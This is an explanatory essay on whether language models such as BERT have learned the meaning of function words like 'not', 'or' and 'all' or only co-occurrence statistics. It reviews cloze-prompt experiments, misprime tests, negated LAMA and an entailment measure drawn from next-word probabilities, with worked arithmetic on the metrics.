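# Testing whether language models have learned what function words mean or only which words occur together

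## Masked-word prediction and what function words rule out

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to assign a probability to each word that might fill a gap in a sentence. To test what a model has learned, researchers often give it pairs of short sentences with a blank, such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) tried this pair on BERT, which Google researchers had published the year before. For the first sentence, the larger version of BERT ranked "bird" highest, followed by "robin", "person", "hunter" and "pigeon". For the second, it ranked "robin" highest, followed by "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly".

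A model that completes "A robin is a ___" with "bird" may have learned that "is a" introduces a category that includes robins. Or "bird" may appear so often near "robin" in the training text that almost any sentence about robins makes it probable. Both explanations predict "bird" here, but they predict different results for "A robin is not a ___". A model that has learned what "not" means should rank "bird" much lower in that sentence, while a model that relies on which words occur together would still rank it near the top.

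In *Negation, Coordination, and Quantifiers in Contextualized Language Models*, Kalouli, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2022) asked whether models have learned what function words such as "not", "or" and "all" mean, or only which words occur with them. Far more experiments have tested negation than coordination ("and", "or") or quantifiers ("all", "some", "no").

### How a model learns to fill blanks

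BERT is a masked language model, trained mainly to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) took this idea from the cloze task of the 1950s, in which people fill in the words missing from a passage. A sentence with a blank for a model to fill is therefore called a cloze prompt.

The procedure starts from ordinary text. Software cuts a passage into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and picks 15% of them at random. A special mask symbol takes the place of 80% of the chosen tokens, random tokens replace another 10%, and the last 10% stay as they were. (The mask symbol does not occur in the tasks for which people later adapt the model, and this mixture softens the mismatch.) For each chosen position the model then computes a score s(w) for every token w in the vocabulary. A function with the name softmax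 turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(w) = exp(s(w)) / Σ exp(s(v)), where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

The penalty at that position is −log p(h), where h is the original token. Training slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine the scores, to lower the penalty, then repeats the process on more text.

For example, suppose the vocabulary had only three words, and the scores for the blank in "A robin is a ___" were 3 for "bird", 1 for "penguin" and 0 for "tree". Softmax gives these words probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.17 if the hidden word was "bird" and 3.17 if it was "tree".

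Over a large text, the average penalty from this formula is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word fills that context, so truth matters only to the extent that it shapes what people write. A model could still learn "not" this way, because people seldom write that a robin is not a bird, and a perfect predictor would reflect this. Testing is needed to find out how close a real model comes.

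A left-to-right model uses the same softmax and the same penalty but predicts each token only from the tokens before it. GPT, which OpenAI published shortly before BERT, works this way, as do most later generative models. The difference hardly matters for many cloze prompts, because the blank comes at the end. Ettinger chose sentences of that form so that both types of model could be tested. The difference matters a little for the robin sentences, because Ettinger placed a full stop after the blank, and BERT can use it to detect that the sentence ends there. A left-to-right model doesn't see the full stop, so "bird" after "A robin is not a" could be the start of "bird of prey", which would make the sentence true.

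Much of the early work uses two close relatives of BERT. RoBERTa (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) is the same kind of model trained for longer, on 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16, and without BERT's second training task, which was to predict whether one passage really followed another. ALBERT (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) is smaller. It uses the same parameters in every layer and stores its vocabulary more compactly, so its base version has 12 million parameters, about a ninth as many as BERT's base version. Even the larger version of BERT, with 340 million parameters, is tiny by 2026 standards.

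### Function words and the company they keep

Linguists distinguish content words such as "robin", "small" and "fly", which carry most of a sentence's content, from function words, which have little content of their own and serve a grammatical or logical purpose. The border is not sharp. English gains new nouns all the time and new conjunctions hardly ever, but prepositions fall somewhere in between. For example, "without" negates much as "not" does but also has some content of its own. For decades, search engines and text-mining programs discarded function words as "stopwords" because they add little to what a text is about. This is reasonable for finding documents on a topic, but not for distinguishing a claim from its denial.

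What a function word's meaning allows or rules out in the rest of the sentence is its semantic constraint. The rival source of correct answers is co-occurrence statistics, that is, counts of how often words appear together in the training text. Imagine a training text of six sentences:

- A robin is a small bird.
- The robin is a garden bird.
- A robin is not a bird of prey.
- A penguin is a bird.
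- A robin sat in the tree.
- An oak is not a shrub but a tree.

The table gives the number of sentences in which each pair of words occurs together.

| | bird | tree |
|---|---|---|
| robin | 3 | 1 |
| penguin | 1 | 0 |
| oak | 0 | 1 |
| not | 1 | 1 |

In the row for "robin", the count for "bird" is three times the count for "tree". In the row for "not", the two counts are equal, which is about what one would expect for a word that can appear with almost anything. A program that filled blanks by adding up the rows for the words in the prompt would therefore put "bird" in both robin sentences. The third sentence is true and contains "not", but it strengthens the link between "robin" and "bird" in the counts.

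BERT uses the order of words as well as which words occur together. In another of Ettinger's tests, BERT had to complete two-sentence stories, and the larger model had the expected word among its top five predictions for 53% of them. When Ettinger shuffled the words of the first sentence, the figure fell to 39%. Many of the items the model still got right contained a telltale word, such as "touchdown" where the answer was "football". So a model may rely on meaning for some sentences or words and on co-occurrence for others.

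Kalouli and colleagues also describe concordances, recurring combinations of words, such as "bird of prey", that a model can reproduce from its training text. A concordance can include a function word, such as "not" in "not a bird of prey". This makes tests harder to design, because a model might complete a familiar negated phrase correctly without understanding "not" in other contexts.

### The meanings in terms of sets

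The tests rely on a few ideas from formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that describes meaning with logic and set theory. A noun such as "mother" stands for the set of all mothers, and function words describe how sets and their members relate.

| Word | Example | In sets | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | Maria is not a mother | Maria ∈ complement of MOTHERS | Maria is outside the set of mothers |
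| and | Joe is a dolphin and a mammal | Joe ∈ DOLPHINS ∩ MAMMALS | Joe is in both sets |
| or | Joe is a cook or a sailor | Joe ∈ COOKS ∪ SAILORS | Joe is in at least one of the sets |
| all | All Ps are Q | P ⊆ Q | Every P is also a Q |
| some | Some Ps are Q | P ∩ Q ≠ ∅ | P and Q share at least one member |
| no | No Ps are Q | P ∩ Q = ∅ | P and Q share no member |

The last three rows give the textbook account of quantifiers as relations between two sets, an idea already implicit in Aristotle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005).

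Negation works differently in sentences about an individual and sentences about a whole kind. "Maria is a mother" and "Maria is not a mother" are contradictories, so exactly one of them is true. "A robin is a bird" puts all robins inside the set of birds, and "A robin is not a bird", on its usual general reading, puts them all outside it. These cannot both be true, but with another word in place of "bird", both can be false. Some robins are female and some are not, so neither "A robin is a female" nor "A robin is not a female" is true of robins in general. Logicians call such sentences contraries. A test requires only that no word can make both sentences true, so every true completion of one is a false completion of the other.

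"All Ps are Q" and "No Ps are Q" are contraries as well, provided there are any Ps. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Square of Opposition* points out that modern logic counts "all unicorns have horns" and "no unicorns have horns" as both true, because there are no unicorns to serve as counterexamples. This exception doesn't affect prompts about robins and insects, since both exist.

The word "not" also does not reverse everything in its sentence. Kalouli and colleagues give the example "Joe isn't sick with covid again", which denies that Joe has covid now but still suggests that Joe had it before.

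### From "some" to "some but not all"

People often infer more from a sentence than the table provides. If told that Mary is patriotic or quixotic, most would conclude that she is not both and that the speaker does not know which she is. Neither conclusion follows from the union in the table. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners reach them by reasoning that a speaker who knew both were true would have said "and" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Disjunction"). A speaker can also cancel the "not both" inference without contradiction, as in "Mary invited John or Bill or both". That would be impossible if "not both" were part of what "or" means.

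"Some" works the same way. It is the weakest word on a scale that runs through "several", "many" and "most" up to "all", and a speaker who uses it suggests that "all" does not apply. Linguists call this scalar strengthening. Under the literal meaning of "some", "Some insects have legs" must be true if "All insects have legs" is. Under the strengthened meaning, "some but not all", the two sentences cannot both be true. Whether a model is wrong to offer "legs" for both "All insects have ___" and "Some insects have ___" therefore depends on whether "some" is read in its strengthened meaning, which people can adopt or drop.

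### Hurford's constraint

In 1974 the linguist James Hurford observed that "A or B" sounds wrong when one of the two entails the other. Marty and Romoli (2022), in *Varieties of Hurford disjunctions*, illustrate the constraint with a pair:

- John studied in Paris or in France. (odd)
- John studied in Paris or somewhere else in France. (natural)

Both sentences convey that John studied in France, and the natural one is even longer. The problem with the first therefore cannot be that it is false. Noticing the problem also requires knowing that Paris is in France, and so that "Paris" entails "France". "And" has no such constraint, so "Joe is a dolphin and a mammal" is acceptable even though every dolphin is a mammal.

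Researchers still disagree about why the first sentence is odd. One explanation is that it is redundant, since "John studied in France" means the same in fewer words. But then "John studied in Paris, or he studied in France but not in Paris" should be just as odd, and people accept it. Another explanation is that "or" suggests the speaker doesn't know whether John studied in France, even though the sentence commits the speaker to saying he did. This does not easily explain "Everyone who studied in Paris or in France was admitted", which is still odd but doesn't suggest that the speaker is ignorant of anything. Marty and Romoli review four prominent theories and find that none explains all their examples.

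The constraint also has apparent exceptions. "John did some or all of the homework", an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Hurford Disjunctions*, is ordinary English, although doing all of the homework entails doing some of it. The usual explanation is that "some" here means "some but not all", so neither half entails the other and the constraint holds. Tomioka (2021), in *Scalar Implicature, Hurford’s Constraint, Contrastiveness and How They All Come Together*, notes that linguists have taken phrases like this as evidence that grammar can produce the stronger meaning without any reasoning about the speaker. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) deals with disjunctions that name the same option twice without being redundant, because each mention is grouped with a different neighbour.

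### False sentences and odd ones

Hurford's constraint and the rule for "not" both rule out certain words, but for different reasons. Filling the blank in "A robin is not a ___" with "bird" makes the sentence false. With "France" in the blank, "John studied in Paris or in ___" is true whenever John studied in Paris, but hardly anyone would say it. "Some insects have legs" is also true, and at worst misleading.

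A program that learns from text will find it hard to distinguish false sentences from clumsily redundant ones. Writers avoid both, so both should be rare in the training data, and a good predictor should give both a low probability. A model that puts "France" after "Paris or in" has predicted badly how people talk, probably because the two names so often appear together. This error does not make the statement about John false, so counting it with "A robin is not a bird" combines two different kinds of error.

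## How a model can predict the right word without using the function word

Suppose a test has 1,000 sentences that each end in a blank. 980 are affirmative, and the right answer is "bird". The other 20 contain "not", and for simplicity their only right answer is "fish". A program that always answers "bird" scores 98%. It gets every negated sentence wrong, and deleting "not" from the test wouldn't change its answers.

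Scoring the two kinds of sentence separately would expose the problem, but the usual measures of prediction accuracy combine them. For example, McCarthy (2026), in *LAMB*, reports that a new masked language model for Latin recovers 55.09% of the hidden tokens in text it wasn't trained on. This figure helps in choosing between Latin models, but it combines verb endings, names and conjunctions, and a model could reach it whether or not it understood "non".

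### How little the training penalty changes

Suppose the same 1,000 sentences are training text. A program that ignores "not" does best by giving "bird" a probability of 0.98 and "fish" 0.02 in every sentence. Its penalty, −log p, is 0.02 when the hidden word is "bird" and 3.91 when it is "fish", for an average of 0.098. A program that uses "not" perfectly has a penalty of zero, so learning the word lowers the average penalty by 0.098 per sentence. The table shows how this reduction changes with the text.

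| Training sentences | Penalty without using "not" | Penalty using "not" | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% negated, always "fish" | 0.098 | 0 | 0.098 |
| 2% negated, half "fish" and half "bird" | 0.056 | 0.014 | 0.042 |
| 2% negated, 20 different answers | 0.158 | 0.060 | 0.098 |
| 50% negated, always "fish" | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The second row includes phrases like "not a bird of prey", which reduce the gain from learning "not" by more than half. The gain is also smaller because negated sentences are rare. If half of the sentences were negated, as in the last row, it would be seven times as large.

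These gains apply only to sentences where "not" determines the answer, which are a small part of any real text. McCarthy's Latin model averaged a penalty of 2.28 per hidden token. If one hidden token in 1,000 depended on negation as in the first row, learning "not" would lower a model's overall average by about 0.0001. A large enough model with enough training may still make this gain, but many other improvements would lower the average more.

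### BERT on robins and trees

Ettinger's 2019 experiments found this pattern in a real model. Ettinger took 18 nouns, such as "robin", and nine categories, such as "bird", from a 1983 study of how people's brains respond to negation. Each noun appeared in an affirmative and a negated sentence, and each sentence had two possible completions, the noun's own category and a different one. For "robin", these were "bird" and "tree".

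In the affirmative sentences, both versions of BERT always had the right category among their top five predictions. The smaller version ranked it first in only 39% of cases and the larger in 44%, but every miss repeated the noun, as in "A daisy is a daisy", which is true but not very informative. When Ettinger compared only the two listed completions, both versions gave the true one the higher probability in all of the affirmative sentences and none of the negated ones. The affirmative results alone would have shown that BERT associates robins with birds, but not whether it had learned what "not" means.

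"A robin is not a tree" is true, but people rarely have a reason to write it, so a good predictor of text should also give "tree" a low probability. The 0% result shows that BERT's ranking of the two words doesn't follow truth. It is weaker evidence that "not" has no effect on BERT, because "not" could lower a word's probability and still leave it ranked above the other.

The 1983 study measured the N400, an electrical response of the brain about 400 milliseconds after a word, which tends to be larger the less expected the word is. The responses indicated that people, too, expected "bird" more than "tree" after "A robin is not a". These people knew what "not" means and, given time, would have rejected "A robin is not a bird". A first reaction that follows word association is therefore compatible with knowing the meaning. BERT, however, has no slower second reaction when it fills a blank.

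Ettinger then tried sentences from a later study, half of them chosen to be more natural to say. One natural pair was "Most smokers find that quitting is/isn't very ___", with "difficult" or "easy" as the completion. On the natural negated sentences, the smaller BERT gave the true completion the higher probability in 87.5% of cases and the larger BERT in 100%. On the less natural negated sentences, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very ___", both were back at 0%.

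Each group had only eight sentences, so 87.5% is seven out of eight. Ettinger thinks the difference probably arose because statements of the natural kind are more frequent in the training text, and doubts that naturalness itself caused it. This is plausible, but Ettinger did not count how often such statements appear. BERT's other predictions also suggest that it did not capture what the sentences meant. The larger version's top five predictions included "nice", "good" and "romantic" both for what a fast food dinner on a first date is and for what it isn't.

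### How much survives when the sentence is in pieces

Another way to test whether a model needs the whole sentence is to shuffle or remove some of its words. One of Ettinger's two-sentence stories describes a man who catches a pass and scores a touchdown, then continues, "There was nothing he enjoyed more than a good game of ___". Shuffling the first sentence of each story, as described earlier, lowered the larger model's top-five accuracy from 53% to 39%. Cutting the second sentence down to the two words before the blank, "game of" in this example, lowered it from 53% to 32%, and making both changes lowered it to 21%.

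BERT still answered correctly in about two-fifths of its original successes when it was given only a jumble of words and a two-word phrase. Words such as "touchdown" may have led it to those answers. Researchers call it a shortcut when a model reaches an answer from associated words without using the meaning of the sentence.

A different test shows BERT's use of word order more clearly. Ettinger swapped the roles of two nouns, so that one sentence ended in "which customer the waitress had ___" and the other in "which waitress the customer had ___".

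The two sentences contain the same words, so a program that ignores order must give "served" the same probability in both. The larger BERT ranked "served" first both times, but gave it a probability 0.6 higher in the first sentence, where it makes sense. Looking only at the top answer would have hidden this difference.

### Misprimes

If a model can get right answers by association, planting an associated word should also make it give wrong ones. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, did this by putting a single word and a question mark before the sentence. Given "Birds can ___", the larger BERT ranked "fly" first and gave "talk" a probability of about 6%. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", it gave "talk" a probability of about 82%.

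Kassner and Schütze call the planted word a misprime, after priming, the psychological effect in which one stimulus influences the response to the next. They used factual prompts that the larger BERT had completed correctly, so accuracy started at 100%, and tried four kinds of misprime. For "Munich is located in ___", examples of the first three are "Dinosaurs?" (a random word), "Somalia?" (the answer to another prompt of the same type) and "Prussia?" (a wrong answer that BERT had already ranked high). The fourth kind was like the third, but with 20 short neutral sentences, such as "Good to know", between the misprime and the prompt. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for four of their prompt sets.

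| Prompts | Number | Random word | Answer of the same type | High-ranked wrong answer | The same, 20 sentences earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplaces | 386 | 11.7 | 44.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| Wikidata facts whose answer many subjects share | 7,034 | 22.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
| Common sense | 146 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 82.9 | 70.6 |
| Questions from a reading test | 51 | 33.3 | not tested | 68.6 | 60.8 |

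The random words, which are the control, caused smaller drops than the other words in every set, so an odd word at the start is not enough to explain the larger drops. But they still lowered scores by 22 points in the biggest set and 52 in the common-sense one, so part of the effect probably comes from the strange format. Kassner and Schütze also picked the high-ranked wrong answers from words that BERT already rated as likely, so a smaller change in its predictions could put them first.

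These may not all be errors. Words tend to recur within a passage, so a writer who begins with "Talk?" may well go on to discuss talking, and some birds can talk. A model that predicts text should therefore give the planted word some weight. But the planted word has no bearing on where Munich is, and people would ignore it. Kassner and Schütze suggest that BERT relies mainly on how similar the prompt is to its training text or to the words just before it, rather than on knowledge of the facts.

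In a later paper, *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming* (2020), Misra, Ettinger and Rayz put either a related or an unrelated word before a sentence with a missing word. For "I want to become a ___", for example, they compared the probability of "pilot" after "airplane" and after "table". Compared with unrelated words, related words usually raised the probability of the expected answer when the sentence left the answer open, but often lowered it when the sentence already pointed strongly to one answer. In "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast", the larger BERT gave "bacon" a probability of 78% after "meteorite". After "pork", its top prediction was "eggs", at 20%, and "bacon" was not in its top five.

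A program that added up co-occurrence counts, like the one in the robin example, would have made "bacon" more likely after "pork". BERT's predictions depend on how the cues interact, so it is hard to tell from a right answer alone which cues produced it.

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found a related effect in generative models. They tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models and found that any word in the prompt, even a random one, becomes more likely as the next word. If "Promotion" comes before a question about the color of mangoes, "Promotion" becomes a more likely answer. Such words often became 10 to 100 times as likely, but their probabilities started between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so most would still be much less likely than the top prediction. This fits the BERT control, in which the model often still gave the right answer after a random word was added.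 False statements in the prompt had a stronger effect than true ones.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same for whole sentences in 26 models. "Paris is part of France" becomes a more likely reply to "Which country is Tokyo in?" if it appears in the prompt. The effect shrinks as models grow but doesn't disappear. This matters for negation because "Madrid is not the capital of France" puts "Madrid" in the prompt, as an affirmative sentence would.

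### Why a perfect model can also score badly

With negated sentences, low accuracy can be just as misleading as high accuracy, because "A robin is not a ___" has many right answers. Suppose 1,000 words fit equally well and a perfect model gives each a probability of 0.1%. If the test accepts only the word that one writer used, the perfect model will be marked right about once in 1,000 tries. A model that always predicts "bird" will also score close to zero, so the test can't distinguish the two models.

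This is why Ettinger measured accuracy only on the affirmative sentences and compared two fixed completions on the negated ones. The blank can also be filled by a different type of word than expected. In Kassner and Schütze's comparison of opposed sentences, BERT completed "The capital of X is not ___" with "listed" and "known", both of which are grammatical.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, deal with the problem by not asking for any particular answer. They put a question such as "What is the capital of Spain?" to a model, and if the reply is right, they ask "What is not the capital of Spain?" and check two things:

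- whether the answer changes
- whether a changed answer is still of the same type, here a city

Their data contain 105,048 examples from six existing benchmarks, with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" as the negation. Under negation, the eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. When the answer did change, the new one was still of the right type 87% to 98% of the time. Models were also more likely to repeat original answers given with higher confidence, although high confidence in an answer such as Madrid should make it easier to avoid.

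The repeated answers show that models newer than BERT still have this problem. But people rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model might treat the "not" as a mistake, so it wouldn't necessarily misread "not" in an ordinary report or contract. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) describes a similar gap between nearly perfect accuracy on affirmative prompts and much lower accuracy on negated ones, even though the models' internal scores respond to "not".

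### Whether a perfect predictor would need meaning

The discussion so far treats prediction and meaning as rivals, but they may not be if prediction is good enough. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects language to something outside it. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, replied that people's reasons for writing leave traces of meaning in the text, and they proved this for one relation, entailment, under certain assumptions.

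The simplest version assumes that speakers pick at random from the sentences they believe are true. Suppose Joe has no cat, one cat or two cats, each with probability 1/3, and only three sentences exist: "Joe has no cat", "Joe has a cat" and "Joe has two cats". If Joe has two cats, the last two sentences are true, and the speaker says each half of the time. The chance of hearing "Joe has two cats" and then "Joe has a cat" is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/12, the same as the chance of hearing "Joe has two cats" twice.

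The probabilities differ in the other direction. "Joe has a cat" followed by "Joe has two cats" again has a probability of 1/12, but "Joe has a cat" twice has a probability of 5/12, because the speaker can also say it twice when Joe has only one cat. In general, for this speaker, sentence x entails sentence y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx). Any situation in which x is true and y is false adds to p(xx) but not to p(xy), so the two are equal only if no such situation exists.

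Real people don't talk like this. The more realistic version follows Grice and assumes speakers who try to be informative and brief, and who gain nothing by telling listeners what they already know. For them, entailment shows up in a slightly longer formula:

E(x, y) = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

The symbol $ marks the end of the text. The first two terms compare the chance of adding y after x with the chance of stopping there. The last two make the same comparison for y after y, with the sign reversed. A score of zero means y is as redundant after x as after itself, which is expected if x entails y.

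For example, suppose people who have written "I have two cats" add "I have a cat" one thousandth as often as they stop. If they repeat "I have a cat" at the same rate, the score is log 0.001 − log 0.001 = 0. Suppose they also add "One is orange" twice as often as they stop, but repeat that sentence only one thousandth as often. The score is then log 2 − log 0.001, or about 7.6, so "I have two cats" does not entail "One is orange".

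The proof assumes a perfect predictor, but real models are imperfect. The formula depends on how often people write the same sentence twice in a row, which is rare, so getting this probability wrong barely increases a model's training loss. Counting sentences instead of using a model would require far too much text. Merrill and colleagues estimate about 10 billion sentences for pairs of four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and ten million times as much for pairs of ten-word sentences. In an artificial language with seven utterances and three possible situations, even a simple model that looked at three utterances at a time gave entailed pairs scores closer to zero than it gave other pairs.

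### The test works backwards

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the formula on GPT-2, several Llama models and others, using pairs of English sentences that people had labeled for entailment. The scores separated the entailed pairs from the rest better than chance, and better than sentence length alone could, but in the wrong direction. Entailed pairs should have scored lower, close to zero, but they scored higher on the broad collections of sentences.

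A likely reason the test points in the wrong direction is that people repeat themselves more than the theory predicts. In several collections of text, between 0.24% (Wikipedia) and 1.88% (news) of sentences followed logically from the five sentences before them. If speakers always avoided redundancy, the figure should be less than 0.01%. Some of these sentences repeat a point for emphasis, such as "Not an orange- a lemon" in a restaurant review, where the reviewer had just complained about a lemon in the beer. Others sum up or draw a conclusion. Adding listeners who mishear to the theory did not correct the direction of the test. Adding explanations might, but that version does not yet predict when the direction should change.

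The original direction of the score worked better on pairs built around "and" and "or", but the reversed direction worked better on pairs built around "all" and "some". Someone who wants to use a model's probabilities to detect entailment therefore has to know some of the right answers first, to find out which direction to use. The models' tendency to copy from the prompt could also distort the score. Merrill and colleagues point out that it could inflate p(yy). It could also favor a second sentence that shares many words with the first, and a comparison with sentence length does not rule this out.

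The 2024 results are good evidence that real models' probabilities carry some information about how sentences relate in meaning, but the results are far from enough to show that a model has learned what "or" or "all" rules out.

### A working criterion

A useful criterion must be stricter than accuracy but should not demand perfection, because people's first reactions would fail that standard. By one criterion that fits the evidence, a model has learned a function word's semantic constraint to the extent that the word shifts the model's probabilities in the right direction with any content words, in sentences that do not match the training text, and in combination with other function words.

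The first condition is that a function word must have its effect across a wide range of subjects. "Not" should make "bird" less likely after "robin", "tool" less likely after "hammer", and "Madrid" less likely after "the capital of Spain". Current models do this inconsistently. Claude Sonnet 5 changed from 35% to 74% of its answers under negation, depending on the benchmark.

Ettinger's sentences about smokers leave the second in doubt. BERT may have done well by reproducing a familiar phrase, since people often write that quitting isn't easy. To settle this, researchers need to control a model's training text or, if they can't, estimate from corpus counts how much the frequency of a phrase contributes to its predictions.

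The third condition detects a model that has learned only a rough rule, such as "after 'not', avoid the usual category". Such a model would do well on "A robin is not a ___" and "A robin is not a fish or a ___", where "bird" would make the sentence false. It would fail on "A robin is not a fish but a ___", where "bird" is the obvious answer.

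## Comparing predictions for pairs of opposed sentences

If a model has learned what "not" means, adding "not" to a sentence with a missing word should change the model's predictions for that word. Researchers can check this without deciding in advance which answers are right. They compare the model's predictions for a minimal pair, two prompts that differ only in the function word. If no word can make both sentences true, a word that ranks high in both sets of predictions must be wrong in at least one of the sentences.

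### Two measures of agreement

Overlap@k measures how far the top k predictions for the two sentences coincide. If A and B are the two sets of k words, a natural definition is

overlap@k = |A ∩ B| / k,

averaged over all the pairs in a test. BERT's top five predictions for "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___" had two words in common, "bird" and "robin", so overlap@5 is 40%. Overlap@1 is zero, because the top word changed from "bird" to "robin". By that measure BERT passes, although "A robin is not a robin" is no truer than "A robin is not a bird".

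The Spearman rank correlation compares the order of all the words. If n is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's ρ is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. Suppose a vocabulary has only five words, and "not" moves "bird" from first place to last. "Bird" moves four places and each of the other words moves one, so the sum of the squared changes in rank, Σd², is 16 + 4 = 20 and ρ is 0. In a vocabulary of 30,000 words, moving the top word to the bottom lowers ρ only to 0.9998, and moving the top 100 words lowers it only to 0.98. ρ can therefore be high whether a model ignores "not" or ranks exactly the right words lower because of it.

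### Negated LAMA

Kassner and Schütze used both measures to test negation. They started from LAMA, a set of cloze prompts that Fabio Petroni and colleagues had published in 2019 to find out how many facts language models store. They added a negation to each template or question, so that "The theory of relativity was developed by ___" became "The theory of relativity was not developed by ___". The resulting test, negated LAMA, has 42,867 negated sentences:

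- 5,527 about where and when people were born or where they died
- 34,039 based on facts from Wikidata
- 2,996 common-sense statements from a database called ConceptNet, chosen because they were easy to negate
- 305 based on questions from a reading test

The first two groups make up 92% of the sentences but come from only 44 templates, such as "X was not born in ___". One awkward template can therefore affect a thousand or more results.

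The table compares BERT-large with one version of ELMo, a language model from 2018. "Same top word" is overlap@1.

| Prompts | Number | BERT-large: correlation | BERT-large: same top word | ELMo: correlation | ELMo: same top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplaces | 2,937 | 0.88 | 20.1% | 0.96 | 22.9% |
| Birth dates | 1,825 | 0.57 | 0.3% | 0.91 | 7.5% |
| Places of death | 765 | 0.87 | 13.2% | 0.96 | 80.7% |
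| Wikidata: one-to-one facts, such as capitals | 937 | 0.47 | 22.7% | 0.93 | 56.5% |
| Wikidata: facts whose answer many subjects share | 20,006 | 0.85 | 45.0% | 0.96 | 89.4% |
| Wikidata: facts with several right answers | 13,096 | 0.89 | 54.2% | 0.96 | 80.5% |
| Common sense | 2,996 | 0.89 | 31.3% | 0.96 | 53.5% |
| Reading-test questions | 305 | 0.87 | 41.9% | 0.96 | 53.1% |

Kassner and Schütze concluded that the models distinguish poorly between positive and negative sentences. A reviewer of their paper asked whether high rank correlations were good evidence of this, and the arithmetic above suggests the concern was reasonable. In response, Kassner and Schütze took prompts that BERT-large had answered correctly and compared each with a prompt about a different subject, such as "Einstein born in ___" with "Newton born in ___". These pairs had significantly lower correlations than the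 pairs that differed only in "not", except for birth dates and one-to-one facts. For most types of prompt, "not" therefore changed BERT's ranking less than a new subject did. The comparison doesn't establish how low the correlation should be for a model that understands "not".

Some individual predictions are clearer evidence. BERT-large gave "fly" a probability of about 61% after "Birds can" and 74% after "Birds cannot". The probability of "Plato" rose from 22% for "Platonism is named after ___" to 79% when the sentence was negated. The probability of "dog" fell only from about 90% for "A beagle is a type of ___" to 82% for its negation. BERT did better on "Lexus is owned by ___", where negation changed its top prediction from "Toyota" to "Ferrari". After "X was not born in", it sometimes predicted countries instead of cities. Kassner and Schütze consider this natural, because a city is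 more informative than a country in the positive sentence but less informative in the negative one.

### How often answers change without a change in meaning

These figures are easier to interpret if we know how often a model changes its answer when the meaning stays the same. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) collected 328 phrasings for 38 types of Wikidata fact. One pair was "Seinfeld originally aired on ___" and "Seinfeld premiered on ___". For facts with a single right answer, BERT-large gave the same top answer to both phrasings in 61% of such pairs, compared with 59% for BERT-base, 52% for RoBERTa-base and 50% for ALBERT-base.

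BERT-large therefore changed its answer in 39% of cases when only the wording changed. It changed its answer in 55% of cases when "not" reversed the meaning of sentences in the largest group in negated LAMA, which also contains Wikidata facts. The tests are not directly comparable, because Elazar and colleagues allowed only answers of a suitable kind, such as cities for a birthplace. BERT would probably have been less consistent if it could have chosen from its whole vocabulary. Some paraphrases, though, change more of a sentence than "not" does. Still, it would be a mistake to credit all of the 55% to an understanding of negation.

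A repeated answer is also weaker evidence of failure if the model was guessing. BERT-large ranked "Paris" first for both "Marcel Oopa died in the city of ___" and its negation, with probabilities of about 10% and 9%. Oopa did die in Paris, but if the 10% reflects BERT's confidence in that fact, then "Marcel Oopa did not die in the city of Paris" is probably true by BERT's estimate. Such guesses may be common, since Elazar and colleagues found that BERT-large gave the right answer to at least one phrasing for only 66% of their facts. Kassner and Schütze acknowledge that their test gives a model no way to indicate that it lacks the answer. Yoon and colleagues reduced this problem in their 2026 test by counting only questions that a model had first answered correctly.

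### Adding "without", "or" and quantifiers

Kalouli and colleagues extended the comparison to more function words with their Inconsistent Dataset. They generated its 1,272 pairs from templates, using family relations, places, occupations and common-sense facts. It has three parts:

- **Negation (534 pairs):** for example, "Cairo is located in ___" and "Cairo is not located in ___", or "A cat sees with ___" and "A cat sees without ___"
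- **Coordination (500 pairs):** for example, "Joe is a dolphin and an ___" and "Joe is a dolphin or an ___"
- **Quantifiers (238 pairs):** for example, "All cars have an ___" and "No car has an ___", or "All shoes have ___" and "Some shoes have ___"

They tested the base versions of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. Each cell below gives overlap@1, overlap@5 and overlap@10, in percent.

| Pairs | BERT | ALBERT | RoBERTa |
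|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 46, 46, 47 | 42, 42, 42 | 38, 40, 41 |
| Coordination | 50, 53, 57 | 61, 80, 81 | 40, 58, 63 |
| Quantifiers | 27, 38, 40 | 27, 28, 31 | 25, 29, 31 |
| Overall | 41, 45, 48 | 43, 50, 51 | 34, 42, 45 |

The overall figures are unweighted averages of the three rows above them, although the negation part has more than twice as many pairs as the quantifier part. Calculated over all 1,272 pairs, overlap@1 would be about 44% for BERT, 47% for ALBERT and 36% for RoBERTa.

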